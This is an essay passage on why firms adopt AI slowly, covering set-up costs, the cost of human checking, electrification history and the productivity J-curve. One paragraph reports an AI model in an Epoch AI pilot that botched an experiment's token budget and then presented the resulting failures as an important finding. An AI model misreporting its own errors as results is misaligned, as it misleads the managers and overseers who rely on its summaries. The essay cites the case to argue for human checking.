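A hypothetical insurance broker with 20 employees wants a model to draft replies to 20,000 claims letters a year. Someone first has to connect the model to the firm's email and claims records, and the old records may be scans or half-finished spreadsheets. The firm has to make sure the model doesn't show one customer's medical history to another. A lawyer has to check whether the firm may send such data to an outside company and who is responsible if a reply wrongly rejects a claim. Then the employees have to learn to use the system.

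| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Connecting the model to email and records | $25,000 |
| Cleaning up data and controlling access | $10,000 |
| Legal advice | $10,000 |
| Training 20 employees for 15 hours each, at $50 an hour | $15,000 |
| Total before the first reply | $60,000 |

Spread over three years, the set-up cost is $20,000 a year. If each reply uses 10 cents' worth of tokens, the token bill is $2,000 a year. A tenfold fall in the token price would save $1,800 a year, or 8 per cent of the total, while halving the set-up cost would save $10,000. A firm with a hundred times as many letters and the same set-up cost would spend far more on tokens than on set-up, which is one reason price may matter more to the heaviest users than to ordinary firms.

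Most firms avoid costs like these by using AI only in ways that need no preparation. According to the NC Department of Commerce, 63 per cent of businesses using AI had made no operational changes to support it. About 16 per cent had created new workflows, 16 per cent had trained existing staff and 7 per cent had bought equipment. Set-up costs therefore don't stop a firm from buying a few chatbot subscriptions, but they may stop it from going further.

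Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI more broadly and invested more in it tended to perform better commercially. This suggests that more extensive adoption is worthwhile, but the evidence is only a correlation, and successful firms may simply have more money to spend on AI.

Kristina McElheran, who studies how firms adopt technology, suspects that the biggest barriers may be inertia and the cost of adjustment, as they were for word processors and the internet. McElheran told MIT Sloan that when one part of a system changes, the others have to keep up or "things start to come unglued". If the broker's model drafts replies in seconds but a manager still approves them once a week, customers wait about as long as before.

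### The cost of checking

Checking is different from these fixed costs because it recurs with every task. Suppose a firm uses Claude Fable 5.2 to draft a report. The model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If it reads 50,000 tokens and writes 5,000, the draft costs 40 cents plus 20 cents. An employee who costs the firm $60 an hour then checks it:

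| | Model | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current price, 15-minute check | $0.60 | $15.00 | $15.60 |
| One tenth of the price, 15-minute check | $0.06 | $15.00 | $15.06 |
| Current price, 5-minute check | $0.60 | $5.00 | $5.60 |

A tenfold price cut lowers the total cost by 3.5 per cent, while a shorter check lowers it by 64 per cent. At these prices, checking costs more than the model whenever it takes longer than 36 seconds. Checking also limits how many reports the firm can produce. At 15 minutes each, one employee can check only 32 a day, even if the tokens are free.

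Price matters more when an agent does a long job. An agent that reads a million tokens at the full price and writes 50,000 costs $10. The same 15-minute check brings the total to $25, and a tenfold cut in token prices would lower it to $16. Cheaper tokens can also make it affordable to automate some of the checking, for instance by having a second model look for mistakes, though a person may still need to check for any it misses.

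How much checking current models need depends on the work. Epoch AI tested this on tasks from its own office, spanning graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, each with its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

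Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. But Epoch AI would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

Some of the mistakes would take an expert to find. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it, and catching the error would have meant checking how the experiment was set up.

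Newer models haven't removed the problem. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models in November, including those two, and that none met its standard for an employee. Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, thinks it is close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer, but he finds that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). If they are also harder to spot, a better model could need fewer corrections but almost as much checking.

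Epoch AI is one small research organisation, and its test was harder than most users' because an employee with a chatbot can ask for changes. Epoch AI also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to follow, each handed over to a model once the model can do it unaided. Adoption would then come in jumps as models improve, and a steady fall in price would have little effect on tasks that models still get wrong.

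### Electric motors in old factories

Useful technologies have spread slowly before. The best-known account is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

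The delay was due in large part to the design of factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners who first tried electricity often replaced the engine with a big motor but kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. A factory could then be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and workers could turn one machine off without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and an owner whose old one still worked had good reason to wait.

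Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson generalised this in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm with ten employees produces ten units a day, then moves two people from production to redesigning the work around a new technology. Output falls to eight units, so measured productivity drops by a fifth. The firm has invested in new procedures and skills, but these don't show up in its accounts as the purchase of a machine would. If the ten employees later produce 12 units, measured productivity rises by half. Plotted over time, this dip and recovery looks like a J. The three economists estimated that counting such hidden investments for computers and software would put US productivity 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017.

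*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by McElheran, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, provides some direct evidence of the same pattern with AI. It uses Census data on US manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted industrial AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, especially older firms. Among firms that survived, earlier adopters grew faster later on. The data predate ChatGPT and cover AI in factories, so the dip may be smaller for a firm that uses a chatbot in its office.

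A token price cut does little to shorten the dip. In the ten-person firm, redesigning the work costs two people's wages, which the firm has to pay regardless of the price of tokens.

### Why generative AI may be different

A firm needs no new building to use a chatbot, and usually no new computers, which may be why generative AI has spread so quickly. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 less than two years after the launch of ChatGPT and found that about 39 per cent had used generative AI. Counting from the first mass-market product, it had spread faster than personal computers or the internet, though at work it had spread only about as fast as the personal computer. In later rounds of the survey, use at work grew from about 31 per cent to 41 per cent in the year to November 2025, and Allen notes that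 the final quarter had the fastest growth so far.

This comparison is partly evidence that price matters. The IBM PC cost about $1,565 when it went on sale in 1981, while anyone who already had a computer or phone could try ChatGPT for free. But ChatGPT has had a free version since its launch, so further cuts in token prices can't provide that advantage again.

The comparison also counts anyone who has used the technology at all, while David's factory figures measure the share of power that came from electricity. A factory with one electric motor and a steam engine for everything else would have barely raised that share. The equivalent for AI would be the share of all work that people do with it. None of the adoption surveys measures this, but the share of workers who use AI daily (12 per cent) is a closer measure than the share who use it at all (41 per cent). Generative AI can therefore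 be ahead of the computer in number of users and still be at an early stage in changing how firms work.

Much of firms' use of AI so far has fitted into existing ways of working, as when factories attached a big electric motor to their old shafts. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 per cent of firms using AI used it only to assist with existing tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Writing and editing was by far the most common use of generative AI.

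### What better algorithms could change

Price and these other barriers, treated separately so far, can be linked. Research that makes models cheaper can also make them more reliable, and more reliable models require less human time.

In a small pilot, METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). The group using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours of active work. If labor costs $60 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $216, so a firm could pay a good deal more for the better model and still save money. The task was unusually easy to check, because checking it only required timing the program.

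AI has also improved quickly at less tidy work, though from a low base. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the result. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test came out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 per cent, partly because of better software around the model. A client would have had to inspect about 40 of the earlier agent's projects to find an acceptable one, but only about six of Fable 5's. The cost of checking for each acceptable project would therefore fall by more than 80 per cent, even if the price of tokens stayed the same.

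Models that are easier to use could reduce set-up costs too. In Epoch AI's test, the models worked with an ordinary Google account and the kind of background information a new employee would get, so no one had to build a connection to each office program. Coding agents can write the software that links a model to a firm's records. That could reduce the $25,000 item in the insurance broker's budget, although someone would still have to check that customers' data stayed private.

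Algorithms that fit more ability into a smaller model may also help with privacy, because a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to an outside company. More than half of the European firms that considered AI and decided against it gave privacy as a reason, so for some of them a small, capable model may matter more than a cheap one. Such a model may not suit firms that lack the staff to run it, though, and lack of expertise was the most common obstacle in the same survey.

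Legal uncertainty is much harder for developers to remove. Euronews (2026) lists it among the main barriers for European businesses and reports that policymakers are trying to simplify the EU's rules on AI and data protection. The broker's lawyer may not know who would be liable for a wrongly rejected claim. A cheaper model would lower the cost of processing claims, and a more accurate one would wrongly reject fewer of them, but courts and lawmakers would still have to decide who is liable.
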